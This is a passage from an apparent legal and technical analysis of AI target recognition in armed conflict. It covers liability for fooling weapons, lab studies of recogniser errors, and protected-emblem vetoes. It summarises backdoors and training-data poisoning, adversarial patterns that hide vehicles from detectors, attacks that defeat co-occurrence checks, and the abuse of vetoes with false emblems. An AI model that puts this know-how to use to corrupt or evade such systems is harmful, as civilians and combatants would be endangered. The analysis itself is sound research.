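The turtles belong in the second row. Beta meant the guns to kill civilians, so handing out the turtles was an unlawful attack and possibly a war crime. In the first row, Beta may lawfully attack Alpha's tanks, including by making Alpha's system mistake them for Beta's. But Beta then has all the duties of an attacker. It must verify the targets and weigh the expected civilian harm, and it may have to wait until few civilians are nearby.

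For the third row, Kwik gives an example from the Second World War, when false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, not to destroy homes. Under Kwik's test, however, an act that foreseeably kills people or destroys property is an attack even if the people responsible would have been equally satisfied had the bombs landed on empty ground.

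The effects of a general loss of accuracy are usually harder to foresee. Smoke that blinds a guided bomb may send it into a field or a house, or leave it on course. Kwik contrasts the bomb with a weapon that protects convoys by firing at people. An opponent who makes that weapon unreliable in towns can expect it to shoot civilians, even without knowing when or where.

Whether sabotage meets the test of foreseeable harm also depends on timing and on how much control the saboteur has over the errors. Suppose Beta corrupts a model's training data to make the model more likely to fire, but Alpha will not use the weapon until next month, in a place it has yet to choose. Kwik regards that harm as too abstract to make the sabotage an attack. He considers backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an opponent plants in a model during training, the most likely to count as attacks because they let the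 opponent decide when and how the errors occur.

The side that is not the attacker still has some duties. If Beta is the attacker, Alpha must still monitor its guns, step in when they endanger civilians, and make them resistant to interference that it could foresee and identify. An army does part of this work in its legal review of a new weapon, before fielding it. If Alpha is the attacker, Beta must still take constant care and may not use a pattern that will obviously make Alpha's guns fire into a crowd. But Beta does not have to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks.

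The framework is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a pattern than to a court afterwards. Kwik concedes that evidence of what Beta knew or wanted will often be missing, secret or deliberately hidden. He suggests inferring intent from the technique, since a backdoor that activates on command is unlikely to be accidental. But Alpha is probably the only party able to analyse why its guns failed, and it has an obvious interest in what that analysis finds.

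### Fooling a machine about protected status

Misses pose little extra danger to civilians, but some ways of causing them look like perfidy or shielding. A patterned uniform may make a soldier undetectable, which resembles camouflage, or it may make the system label him as a civilian or a member of the ICRC. Whether such a false label is perfidy depends partly on who has to be deceived. Kwik prefers to read Article 37 as referring to a human enemy, since a machine only executes its programming. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger when an operator sees the false label and cancels a strike. Knowledge is also a problem, because Beta may see only that its soldiers survive and never learn which label protected them.

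In Kwik's hardest case, Beta causes Alpha's system to falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military compound, and Alpha calls off its strike because the expected civilian harm now looks excessive. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not shielding, because the ban on shielding exists to keep civilians out of danger and no civilians here are in danger. He compares it to spreading a false rumour that families live next to an arms depot, but accepts that one could reasonably argue the opposite.

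The treaty's wording supports the view that its ban on shielding does not cover invented civilians, since Article 51 refers to the presence and movement of civilians, and invented civilians have neither. The best argument against this view is that an army that has called off several strikes for people who did not exist will be slower to believe in the next crowd it sees, which may be real. The attacker's duty is clearer, because an attacker with no good reason to doubt that the people on the screen are real has to count them as civilians.

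### The sentry guns under three approaches

The 2020 *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding statement of the law on new military technologies, had already addressed a related problem. According to Kwik, Rule 45 makes a person who seizes control of a weapon responsible for its use, depending on how much control he has and for how long. The commentary extends this to partial interference. Responsibility moves to the person interfering if he directs the violence at targets of his choice, or intends the weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If he foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate but does not intend it, he may breach his duties of care, but the weapon's user apparently remains the attacker.

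William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, uses the term "parry" for turning violence away from its intended object without taking over the weapon for one's own use. In his view, someone who parries does not take on an attacker's duties.

In another version of the sentry gun story, Beta's pattern makes the guns report rifles at scattered points in the market street, and Beta cannot choose the points. Beta wants to keep the guns busy while its soldiers cross a bridge. It does not want villagers to die, but it knows that the street is full, and six villagers are killed.

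Under Kwik's test, Beta carried out an attack because it could foresee the deaths. It should therefore have weighed those deaths against the value of crossing the bridge before using the pattern, and considered waiting until the market closed. Under the Oslo commentary, Alpha remains the attacker, although Beta may have breached its duty of constant care. Boothby's parry also makes Alpha the attacker, since Beta turned the fire away from its soldiers without choosing where it went. The next table shows who the attacker would be if Beta's intentions or knowledge were different.

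| What Beta wanted or knew | Kwik | Oslo Manual | Boothby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the guns to shoot villagers | Beta | Beta | Beta |
| Wanted the guns to fire indiscriminately | Beta | Beta | Unclear, since Beta chose no target |
| Wanted only a distraction, but foresaw deaths | Beta | Alpha | Alpha |
| Corrupted the training data long before, without knowing where Alpha would use the guns | Alpha | Alpha | Alpha |

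In the third row, the disagreement over who the attacker is determines whether anyone has to weigh the villagers' lives. If Alpha is the attacker, Alpha has that duty but may have no way to notice the pattern until the guns fire, while Beta knows about the pattern but has no duty to weigh those lives. Kwik departs from the *Oslo Manual* to close this gap.

Kwik's solution could apply widely, however. Boothby returned to the subject in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), where he mentions that electronic warfare already makes incoming missiles miss in the war between Russia and Ukraine. A city's defenders can foresee that a missile they deflect will land somewhere. If foresight alone made them attackers, they would have to judge proportionality for every missile, perhaps within seconds. Kwik limits his argument to interference with AI, partly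 because the user often cannot detect it, but AI-guided missiles make that limit less clear. Boothby sees a strong argument that a defender who takes complete control of a weapon and uses it against the side that fired it becomes the attacker. He finds it difficult to call mere deflection an attack, expects many hard cases in between, and describes his thoughts as preliminary.

### What poor discrimination implies

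A separate dispute concerns whether a weapon is unlawful if it cannot reliably tell protected people and objects from military ones. Wood lists a 2020 article by the lawyer Elliot Winter among the works expressing doubt that machines can read the subtle cues involved. He also cites it to support his own claim that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, so Winter's doubts evidently don't extend to every task. The ICRC is concerned about both autonomous weapons and AI that advises people on what to attack. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest. In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, ICRC official Cordula Droege described the aim as setting red lines rather than banning every autonomous weapon.

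Wood, who works on military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, answers that critics have misread the principle of distinction. He says it governs attacks and places duties on people, so dropping a bomb on a barracks can be lawful even though the bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a cleaner. In his example, an enemy command centre has five to ten civilians among its staff, and is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone would kill all the soldiers, but it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol, and would probably kill three to five civilians. Wood argues that a commander with both weapons would be legally obliged to use the drone.

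The obvious objection is that the drone aims at those civilians, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that the drone only executes a process, and that the commander who sent it directed his attack at the command centre. He acknowledges that this step is controversial. If he is right, users must weigh and minimise expected false positives as incidental harm. If he is wrong, a user who expects his system to target civilians by mistake may be breaking the law however few die.

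His example holds up well against deceptive patterns. Even if the opponent made the drone mistake every civilian in the building for a soldier, it would kill no more of them than the bomb, provided it stayed inside. The example holds up less well against placement. Suppose the opponent moves 50 civilians in and the drone misidentifies half of them, a rate consistent with Wood's figures. The bomb would then kill 50 and the drone about 25, so both would exceed the limit of 20. A commander who still believed that eight civilians were inside would choose the drone and expect four deaths. And if the drone searched a whole district instead of one building, it could kill more civilians than the bomb would.

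For wars in which fighters dress as civilians, Wood also proposes holding fire until someone takes part in hostilities, which a machine could often recognise from a weapon and where it is pointing. This rule deals with disguise, although it lets the disguised side shoot first. It works badly against the turtles because their pattern disrupts the weapon recognition it relies on.

The critics' argument is also weak on disguise, because a perfect disguise fools human observers too, and a general requirement to see through it would rule out soldiers with rifles. Their concern about unpredictability is much stronger when mixing is deliberate, since the opponent can change the system's error rate after the user has measured it. Wood accepts that less predictable systems will have fewer lawful uses. By that standard, a commander who cannot estimate how a recogniser will perform against an opponent's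 tricks has little basis for using it among civilians. The ICRC's proposed limits would reach a similar result through a fixed rule, which would be easier to apply. But a ban on weapons that target people would also exclude Wood's drone in the one case where it would spare civilians whom the bomb would kill.

States had not agreed on new rules for lethal autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, ended in Geneva on 21 November after giving government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* relays a Swiss broadcaster's report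 that most countries favoured a binding agreement, that the United States and Russia opposed one, and that delegates replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" after objections. Existing law still applies to these weapons.

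## Laboratory experiments on context, look-alikes and deceptive patterns

An army can weigh a recogniser's expected errors only if somebody has measured them. Laboratory experiments have measured such errors for parts of the problem, mostly using photographs of kitchens, streets and animals. They best cover how recognition depends on context, which is directly relevant to the placement of protected people and objects among military ones.

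### Objects away from their usual surroundings

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, edited photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled object classes. They erased one object at a time and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. Then they ran a classifier that scores how likely each class is to appear in the image. A desk with a keyboard and no monitor should get a higher "keyboard" score than a desk with a monitor and no keyboard, but in one photograph the first scored 1.99 and the second 4.67.

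Across all classes, the classifier made at least one such reversal in 34% of cases. For computer mice the rate was above 90%, even though "mouse" was one of its better classes by the usual measure of accuracy. The classifier was largely recognising desks, which its good test score did not reveal.

That classifier was small by current standards, and it judged the whole image at once, which encourages a model to use the surroundings. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, checked whether newer designs and much larger training sets had removed the problem. They needed a measure of how unusual a pair of objects is, and used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

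NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The result is 1 for objects that always appear together, 0 for objects that appear together as often as chance predicts, and negative for objects that appear together less often. Suppose toasters appear in 1% of images, microwaves in 2%, and both in 0.5%. By chance, both would appear in only 0.02% of images, so the pair scores about 0.61. If cars appear in 20% of images, but cars and toasters appear together in only 0.01%, that pair scores about −0.33.

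For each class, the team tested models on photographs that showed the object with its most typical companions and on photographs that showed it with its least typical ones. Every kind of model did worse with the least typical companions, and scores for individual models dropped by 5.4 to 11.0 points out of 100. Different kinds of model were scored with different measures, so these drops can't be used to rank them. More training data did not obviously help. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text from 400 million examples, dropped by 9.5 points, while OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on about 2 billion examples, dropped by 11.0.

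Photographs of odd pairs might be harder for some other reason, such as clutter, so the team generated 5,523 artificial scenes and controlled how many companions each object had and how typical they were. One classifier, built on a general-purpose vision network called DINOv3, scored about 92 when the main object stood alone, 89 with four typical companions and 48 with four unusual ones. A specialist detector's score dropped much less with unusual companions, from 88 to 77, and fell from 91 to 86 with typical ones. LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that accepts images, had smaller gaps between typical and unusual companions, and these did not grow as companions were added. The effect is widespread, but its size depends heavily on the model.

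Unusual combinations of objects hardly affected people. Volunteers listed everything they could identify in 100 scenes that showed the main object alone and 100 that showed it with objects it never appears with in COCO. They named the main object 98.3% of the time in the first set and 97.3% in the second, while the DINOv3 classifier fell from 98% to 67% on the same scenes. A person who looks at the whole picture could therefore correct many of these errors, but a person who sees only what the software has flagged would not find out about an object it missed.

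### Misses and false reports

Which kind of error a model makes matters a great deal for civilians, but a lower score does not show this. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) counted the errors separately in *ContextShift*. They took photographs of single objects and blended each object, with its appearance unchanged, into a different natural scene. They ran five current detectors on the original and altered photographs.

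| Detector | Change in misses | Change in false reports | Change in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26 | +159% | −48% | −36% |

These are relative changes, so a detector that used to miss 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33 after a rise of 227%. A "false report" here is a box that matches no labelled object, which is a much broader error than classifying a protected object as military. False reports probably fell partly because the researchers chose new backgrounds that contained nothing for a detector to find.

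A detector can miss an object by scoring its candidate box too low or by never proposing a box for it. In the scenes that suited the object least, the share of objects with any candidate box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold, the remedy in the earlier example of ten trucks, recovered only some of the missed objects because the others had no box to score.

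Blending an object into a new scene can leave visible traces, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted unaltered photographs by how well each object suited its scene. The five detectors missed 29–66% more objects in the least suitable scenes than in the middle group. They also missed 8–23% more in the most suitable scenes, which is harder to explain. The researchers suspect that detectors learn very narrow expectations about familiar scenes and miss objects that only partly meet them. Crowding might also contribute, since a typical kitchen contains many small objects that hide one another.

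The results suggest that a recogniser is more likely to miss a launcher placed in a market than to mislabel the stalls. They also suggest that it may miss civilians in places where the training pictures seldom showed any, such as a trench or a vehicle park. Software that counts people near a target could then count too few, which would put those civilians in danger.

It is still unknown whether a civilian bus in a military column would be labelled military because of the vehicles around it, as the theory of context suggests it might be. *ContextShift* could not test this, because its replacement scenes contained no other objects that might influence the label. The keyboard experiment makes the effect plausible, since its classifier reported absent objects when the things usually found with them were present. But that classifier labelled whole images, and a detector that classifies the bus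 itself may be less affected.

Retraining reduces context dependence, but how much varies with the test. When Shetty and colleagues added edited images to the training set, reversals fell from 34% to 25% in their best version, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO detector with about 11,000 altered images, and misses on ordinary photographs fell by 9–21%. The detector also produced 22–36% more detections in total, which is a drawback if many of the extra ones are wrong.

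Gairola and colleagues pasted objects into training images beside things they rarely appear with. This cut the DINOv3 classifier's gap from 22.2 points to slightly below zero on the artificial scenes, but only from 5.5 to 3.9 on real photographs. The result on real photographs is the better guide, because the same image generator had produced the artificial test scenes and some of the extra training scenes. An existing method that pastes objects in without favouring unlikely pairs did nearly as well on both kinds of image, so variety seems to account for most of the gain.

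### Military vehicles in camera images

Detectors trained on everyday photographs do much worse on military footage. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detector on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway showing people, tanks, armoured carriers, howitzers, cars and vans. The main measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false reports. A detection counted as correct only if the box drawn around the object overlapped the true one by at least half. The best detector scored 29.3. On a stricter version of the measure, none reached 10 for small objects seen from the air.

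Those scores slightly understate how well some of the detectors perform. A model trained on civilian vehicles tends to draw its box around a tank's body and leave out the gun barrel, and the test can count that as an error even though the box would be good enough for an operator. Retraining on civilian drone footage improved scores on aerial footage but lowered them on ground footage. For the largest YOLO11 model, the aerial score rose from 13.3 to 18.8, and the ground score dropped from 26.7 to 10.6. The team filmed all the aerial footage in France and all the ground footage in Norway, much of it in snow, so the effects of viewpoint and location can't be separated.

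None of this measures how well a detector separates civilian vehicles from military ones, because the test merged them into one class. For example, one detector might label 50 tanks and 50 vans correctly, while another finds all 100 but calls every van a tank. If both types count as "vehicle", the two detectors get the same perfect score, although the second would have put 50 civilian vans on a target list. The difference can't be recovered from the merged scores, so someone would have to go back to the footage and score a model that has separate classes.

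van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, did use separate classes, all of them military. They collected about 50 pictures each of 18 types of vehicle, from the T-72 tank to a military truck. They then covered part of each picture with grey, in steps of 5%, and asked versions of CLIP to name the vehicle. Some of the cover came in solid blocks or bars, as when a vehicle emerges from behind a wall. The rest was scattered in fine streaks and dots to imitate rain and snow.

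Scattered cover reduced accuracy far more than a solid block did. One model identified 81% of the vehicles correctly in clear pictures. With about 80% of the picture covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under bars and 60.2 under simulated rain. A solid block leaves some parts of the vehicle intact, whereas scattered cover obscures every part a little. Heat maps for another model suggest that under simulated rain it relied less on the vehicle and more on the background, starting at only 20% cover. If that holds generally, partly hiding a vehicle would also make its label depend more on its surroundings. However, the maps illustrate only a few pictures and don't measure the effect.

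Extra training on the 18 vehicles improved accuracy in clear pictures but did not always help in snow. Retraining only a model's final layer raised clear-picture accuracy from 55.6% to 84.0%, but with simulated snow over 30% of the picture, the retrained model got 43.1% right and the original 49.1%. Anyone choosing between the two by an acceptance test on clear pictures would have picked the one that did worse in that much snow. Retraining the whole network raised clear-picture accuracy to 93.3%, and that model did at least as well as the original at every amount of snow.

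The study could not measure false positives, because every picture showed a military vehicle and every available answer was one of 18 military classes. A civilian lorry would also have been assigned to one of these classes, most likely "military truck".

### Radar and vehicles outside the list

Radar recognition has the same difficulty with closed lists of classes, and researchers have long tested for it. Their standard data set is MSTAR, a public collection of radar images from a US programme. According to Srinivas, it covers ten classes of vehicle and has separate images of bare ground and of "confusers", objects that a recogniser should not identify as any of its targets.

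The method in his thesis shows why a recogniser needs such a test. For each class k, the software estimates how probable the image's features y would be if the vehicle belonged to that class, and how probable they would be if it belonged to any of the others. It then picks the class with the highest value of

log[probability of y under class k / probability of y under the other classes]

A civilian bus might score −6 for a tank, −5 for an armoured carrier and −2 for a military lorry. All three scores are negative, which means that each class explains the image worse than its alternatives do. The rule still picks the lorry because −2 is the highest score. To answer "none of these", the software has to reject any image whose best score falls below a threshold. Srinivas tested this by plotting correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moved. Raising the threshold reduces false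 alarms but increases misses.

A confuser can be any vehicle outside the target list, military or civilian, so good results on one set of confusers are weak evidence of how well a system will handle buses, ambulances or farm lorries. The ten target classes include the D7, a bulldozer, and the ZIL-131, a general-purpose lorry, which are not weapons and whose legal status depends mostly on use.

The standard MSTAR test is also rather easy. In the version Srinivas describes, the training images show vehicles from a radar looking down at 17 degrees, and the test images show the same individual vehicles at 15 degrees. He added two harder tests, one with versions of the T-72 tank that were absent from the training set and the other with images taken at 30 degrees. A look-alike civilian vehicle would differ from the training images in more ways than the images in either harder test do.

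Radar researchers have found that networks can also learn to identify a vehicle from the background in MSTAR images. Each image includes some of the ground around the vehicle, and that ground tends to vary with the vehicle's class because of how the programme collected its images. The test images share this pattern, so learning it improves the score. In a war, the same vehicle would stand on different ground, which an opponent could choose.

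### Deceptive patterns

The altered stop sign described earlier fooled a classifier that was given a picture of the sign and only had to name it. A detector in a moving car has to find the sign in a view of the whole street, as the sign's size and angle change. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether altered signs could fool detectors under these conditions. One group ran standard detectors on footage of altered signs and reported that the detectors still recognised them as stop signs. Researchers who had worked on the original signs responded with new patterns designed specifically to fool a detector, and these hid the sign in most frames of their test videos.

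A pattern made to fool a classifier may not fool a detector, but that gives little protection against an opponent who designs patterns for detectors. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, explain that detectors are harder to fool because a pattern has to disrupt both the label and the location the detector assigns to an object. They also cite work in which a pattern placed near an object, without touching it, misled a detector, which means the detector's output depended partly on the object's surroundings.

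Results since then depend greatly on what the experimenters assumed. Reifschneider's patterns on boat hulls hid the boat in fewer than a third of attempts and never caused it to be labelled as something harmless. In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf reported much stronger effects in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, but they knew everything about the detector and altered the video after the camera had recorded it. An opponent would need access to the camera or its output to do the same, so the experiment is closer to a cyber attack than to painting a pattern on a vehicle. It still shows that one pattern can work across different distances, angles and vehicles.

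The footage showed seven military vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Each drove in a circle, so the camera saw it from every side. The researchers laid a single faint pattern over every frame, changing no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. They made the pattern using only footage from 1,500 metres. At the other distances, the detector's average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, an average reduction of 89%. Random noise of the same strength lowered it by less than 1%, so the arrangement of the pattern caused the drop.

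The close-range result is the most informative because the detector had worked well at 1,000 metres, where its score fell from 0.86 to 0.09. At 4,500 metres the score fell by 100%, but from only 0.10.

In another test, the researchers made patterns from footage of two vehicles and tried them on the other seven. They did this for three kinds of recording, each with its own detector. The table shows how much each pattern reduced the detection score, on average, on the kind of recording it was made from and on the other two.

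| Pattern made for | Daytime infrared | Night infrared | Visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime infrared | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Night infrared | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The patterns carried over to new vehicles far better than to new cameras. Using an infrared and a visible-light detector together would therefore have made any one of these patterns less effective, which supports the general case for extra sensors. But changing the recording also meant changing the detector, so the two effects can't be separated using the table. An opponent who knew about both cameras could also try to make a pattern that works on both.

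van Lier and colleagues tested only patterns that make objects vanish. Those patterns hid civilian vehicles as well as military ones. In visible light, the score for the pickup truck fell by 96%, the largest fall of the seven vehicles. In a mixed street, such a pattern would remove the launcher from the screen along with the traffic around it. The researchers point out that a sudden absence of all detections might make an operator suspicious. But if another sensor had already found the launcher, an attacker relying on the camera to check for bystanders would see an empty street.

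The evidence that patterns can create false positives is weaker. The printed turtle in Kwik's example is good evidence that a physical object can be mislabelled from different angles, but it fooled a classifier of everyday objects at close range. These experiments don't show whether a pattern on a bus could make a military detector report an armoured carrier from two kilometres away.

### Checks for unlikely combinations

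Some designers use context to detect deceptive patterns, which may produce a label that can seem plausible alone but doesn't fit the other objects in the image. Cai and colleagues describe a simple check in which the software records which pairs of classes appeared together in its training images. When it analyses a new image, it checks every pair of labels it has assigned and flags possible interference if any pair is missing from the record. An image labelled with a person, a crossing and a stop sign passes. If the "crossing" label is changed to "boat", the image fails because no training image contained both a boat and a stop sign. A stricter version requires each pair to have appeared more than a set number of times.

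Cai and colleagues also showed that an attacker can defeat such a check by making several labels false at once, so that they agree with one another.

Deliberate mixing makes these checks less reliable even when nobody attacks them. If a launcher is parked in a market and the recogniser correctly labels the launcher, the stalls and the shoppers, the check will still report the image as suspect because the combination is unlikely. If a disguise or pattern makes the recogniser label the launcher as a delivery lorry, the check will accept the false label because a lorry fits the scene.

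Busy scenes also trigger more false warnings. Ten classes in one image make 45 pairs. If each genuine pair independently has a 1% chance of being absent from the training record, the probability of at least one warning is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or 36%. War produces many combinations that peacetime photographs lack, such as families beside armoured vehicles or a hospital with soldiers at the gate. A warning could still be useful if it led someone to look again before firing. But a system that automatically discarded detections after a warning would lose many correct ones, including those of civilians in unexpected places.

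### From single images to arranged scenes

COCO has no classes for military and protected objects, so the experiments on context measured how often models missed everyday objects such as toasters and keyboards. They show that surroundings affect many current models, but not how often a model would mistake an ambulance for a target because it was surrounded by a column of tanks. The two studies with footage of both civilian and military vehicles don't measure this either. Liezenga and colleagues merged the classes, and van Lier and colleagues reported how well the detector found each vehicle but not how it labelled the ones it got wrong.

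Nearly all of these tests also score one frame at a time, while a drone may watch a street for minutes. Extra frames may add little when the surroundings cause the miss, because a launcher that stays in the market has the same stalls around it in every frame. They would help more if the launcher moved or were filmed from a new angle.

Average error rates may understate the danger, since an opponent could choose the military vehicles whose recognition depends most on their surroundings, as recognition of the computer mouse did among everyday objects. But the published figures from some of the pattern experiments may be too high, because those experiments gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model, which few real opponents will have.

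Most of the experiments change one thing at a time. Van Woerden and colleagues covered vehicles in place, while Zlotnikov and colleagues moved uncovered objects. An opponent can combine several changes, for example by parking a vehicle with civilian markings under netting in a market. If cover and setting each caused a miss 20% of the time, independently, the two together would cause one 36% of the time. Judging by the heat maps from the partly covered vehicles, the combined figure could be higher, because a model may rely more on the surrounding market when less of the vehicle is visible. None of these experiments let anyone arrange a whole scene, check the recogniser's output, and then rearrange the scene.

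## Systems that recognise protected emblems and people

A designer can also train a machine to recognise what it must not attack, such as red crosses, hospitals and people with their hands up. This task is narrower than target recognition because the machine only has to find a reason to stop, without establishing that anything is a lawful target.

### A weapon that can only abort

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed building this into weapons as a protected-object veto, a function that stops an attack when the system recognises a protected emblem, person or site. The two Australian researchers call it "minimally-just" AI. It works in four steps:

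1. People select the target through the usual military process and give the weapon its target data. They also decide which protected objects they expect near the target.
2. As the weapon approaches, its software searches the area that the strike would affect. It checks for protected symbols and places, signs of surrender, and people whom wounds have taken out of the fight.
3. If the software finds something protected that the planners did not expect, the weapon disobeys its order and follows a failsafe instruction instead.
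4. If it finds nothing of the kind, the strike goes ahead.

Suppose planners order a missile strike on a warehouse without knowing that it became a Red Cross depot last week. The missile's camera picks up the cross on the roof and the missile aborts. Galliott and Scholz also suggest loading the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites into weapons, which would work even in smoke but only while the list was up to date. They accept that some checks are much harder than others. A cross on a flat roof is a simple shape, whereas a wounded soldier may look like one lying in ambush.

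Because the veto can only stop attacks, even a mediocre version could save lives. Suppose an army orders 1,000 strikes, ten of which would hit marked medical sites by mistake. A veto that recognises 70% of emblems would stop seven of the ten. If it also detected an emblem where there was none in 2% of the other strikes, it would stop about 20 of those. Roughly three in four aborts would then be false, which would give commanders a reason to switch the veto off.

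The benefit could also disappear if people relied on the veto. If planners checked targets less carefully because of it and ordered 40 mistaken strikes instead of ten, 12 would get through, more than the ten with no veto. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators may lose their own moral judgement if they leave hard decisions to more complex systems, but they do not apply this warning to the veto.

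They contrast their design with the "ethical governor", a prototype by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. When a robot's tactical software proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are encoded in formal logic. The governor therefore has to determine whether an attack is permissible, including whether it is proportionate, as well as whether a protected object is present. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of their paper, Scholz and Galliott call this "a hard problem".

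For the rocket launcher in the courtyard, the governor would have to weigh harm to the families against the value of destroying the launcher, and could approve an unlawful attack if its information was wrong. The veto would find no emblem and let the strike proceed, so the families' safety would depend entirely on the person who ordered the strike.

### How an opponent could exploit the veto

An absolute veto, which aborts an attack whenever the system detects a protected emblem, would give an opponent a reason to paint red crosses on ammunition lorries. It would also let a single ambulance parked outside an army headquarters prevent an otherwise lawful strike on the building. A relaxed veto, which ignores emblems when the user suspects abuse, reduces this incentive but puts genuine medics at risk.

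| What is at the target | Absolute veto | Relaxed veto |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine ambulance | Aborts | Aborts, unless the user wrongly suspects the ambulance |
| An ammunition lorry with a false red cross | Aborts, so the disguise works | Proceeds if the user suspects the lorry |
| A launcher beside a real hospital | Aborts, so the placement works | May proceed, with patients at risk |
| A launcher beside unmarked families indoors | Proceeds | Proceeds |

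The harm a relaxed veto does to medics depends on how well the user can identify abuse. Suppose 100 vehicles carry red crosses, 80 of them ambulances and 20 ammunition lorries. A check that correctly suspects 80% of the lorries and wrongly suspects 10% of the ambulances would remove protection from 16 lorries and eight ambulances. The overlap bound also applies to the veto, so if the opponent improved the disguise until the two kinds of vehicle looked identical, a check that still caught 16 lorries would remove protection from 64 ambulances.

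The law also makes it hard to automate a decision to relax protection for hospitals. Under Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a civilian medical unit used to commit acts harmful to the enemy loses protection only after the attacker has given a warning that was ignored, and a missile in flight cannot give a warning and wait for a response.

Galliott and Scholz's most important reply to the problem of abuse is that the weapon responds only to unexpected protected objects. If planners know that an opponent has painted crosses on a depot, they can presumably list those crosses as expected, and the weapon will ignore them. But the planners must then judge which crosses are false, and they may be wrong. A real ambulance that drives into the depot after they have finished planning is also in danger, because it carries the emblem they set the weapon to ignore.

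Another reply is to check sites that display the emblem against the Red Cross's information and investigate any that do not match. Wide-area surveillance could also pick up newly painted crosses. Both checks suit buildings better than ambulances, which move. A mismatch would not prove abuse, since a state can authorise its own army's medical units to use the emblem, and those units may have opened a field hospital the day before. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, notes that some armed forces leave medical facilities unmarked to avoid revealing camouflaged units nearby. In some recent conflicts, armed forces and medical organisations have stopped marking staff and vehicles because they feared the emblem attracted fire.

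The weapon would also keep a log, which reviewers could use to identify a commander who repeatedly hides behind false crosses, or an army that ignores real ones. But the review would come after the event, and the log would record only what the software detected. A false cross and a real one could therefore produce the same entry, and an emblem the software missed would not appear at all.

Galliott and Scholz also argue that a target that damages the weapon in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so losing the veto at that point does not matter. This may be true of the target but not of the people around it, since the launcher's crew could fire at the missile while the families were still indoors.

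Someone could deceive the veto by painting a cross that only the machine detects, or by altering a real one so that the machine misses it. Galliott and Scholz relied partly on the 2017 finding that detectors still recognised altered stop signs, but patterns designed to fool detectors later weakened that evidence. They want open access to the veto's code and training images so that researchers can find and fix such weaknesses. Open access would make the veto cheaper for poorer armies and easier to test, but an opponent could study the same files and exploit any weakness before the weapon's owner installed a correction.

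None of these replies helps civilians who display no emblem, are not at a listed protected site and have not made a gesture of surrender, which describes most civilians in most towns. The veto reverses the legal presumption of civilian status because it lets an attack continue unless the system recognises a protected sign. A wider veto could abort the attack whenever the system detected a person who was not clearly a fighter. The system would then have to identify fighters, which the veto was meant to avoid, and an opponent could stop attacks by bringing in a few bystanders.

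### Software that warns an operator

An Australian company has built a related system, Athena AI, that warns the operator instead of aborting an attack. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a classifier that identifies protected symbols, non-combatants, and signs of surrender and injury, then alerts the operator that the person or object cannot be targeted. The project started in 2018 and drew on Galliott and Scholz's idea. The paper's authors include Scholz and Stephen Bornstein of Athena AI, so this is the developers' own account.

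Roberson and colleagues began with difficult targeting scenarios written by a former military legal officer. Workshops with lawyers, philosophers and human factors specialists then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The operator can see the software's confidence in each label and the estimated probability of blast damage. The team gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and describes independent evaluation as part of its ongoing work. It also does not explain how the software identifies non-combatants who have no emblem or visible injury, the category that matters most for civilians.

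In a product sheet, Athena AI (2023) advertises both better compliance with the law of armed conflict and a faster route from sensor to weapon. These aims can conflict. An operator who sees a red cross on a lorry could ask whether anyone knows of a medical unit there, but asking takes time. If the operator has only a few seconds, the software's warning may be the only check.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes Athena AI as commercially available. The researchers tested how officer cadets responded to labels that imitated its output, some of them deliberately wrong, so the results concern the cadets' decisions, not the software's recognition ability.

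### An emblem for several kinds of sensor

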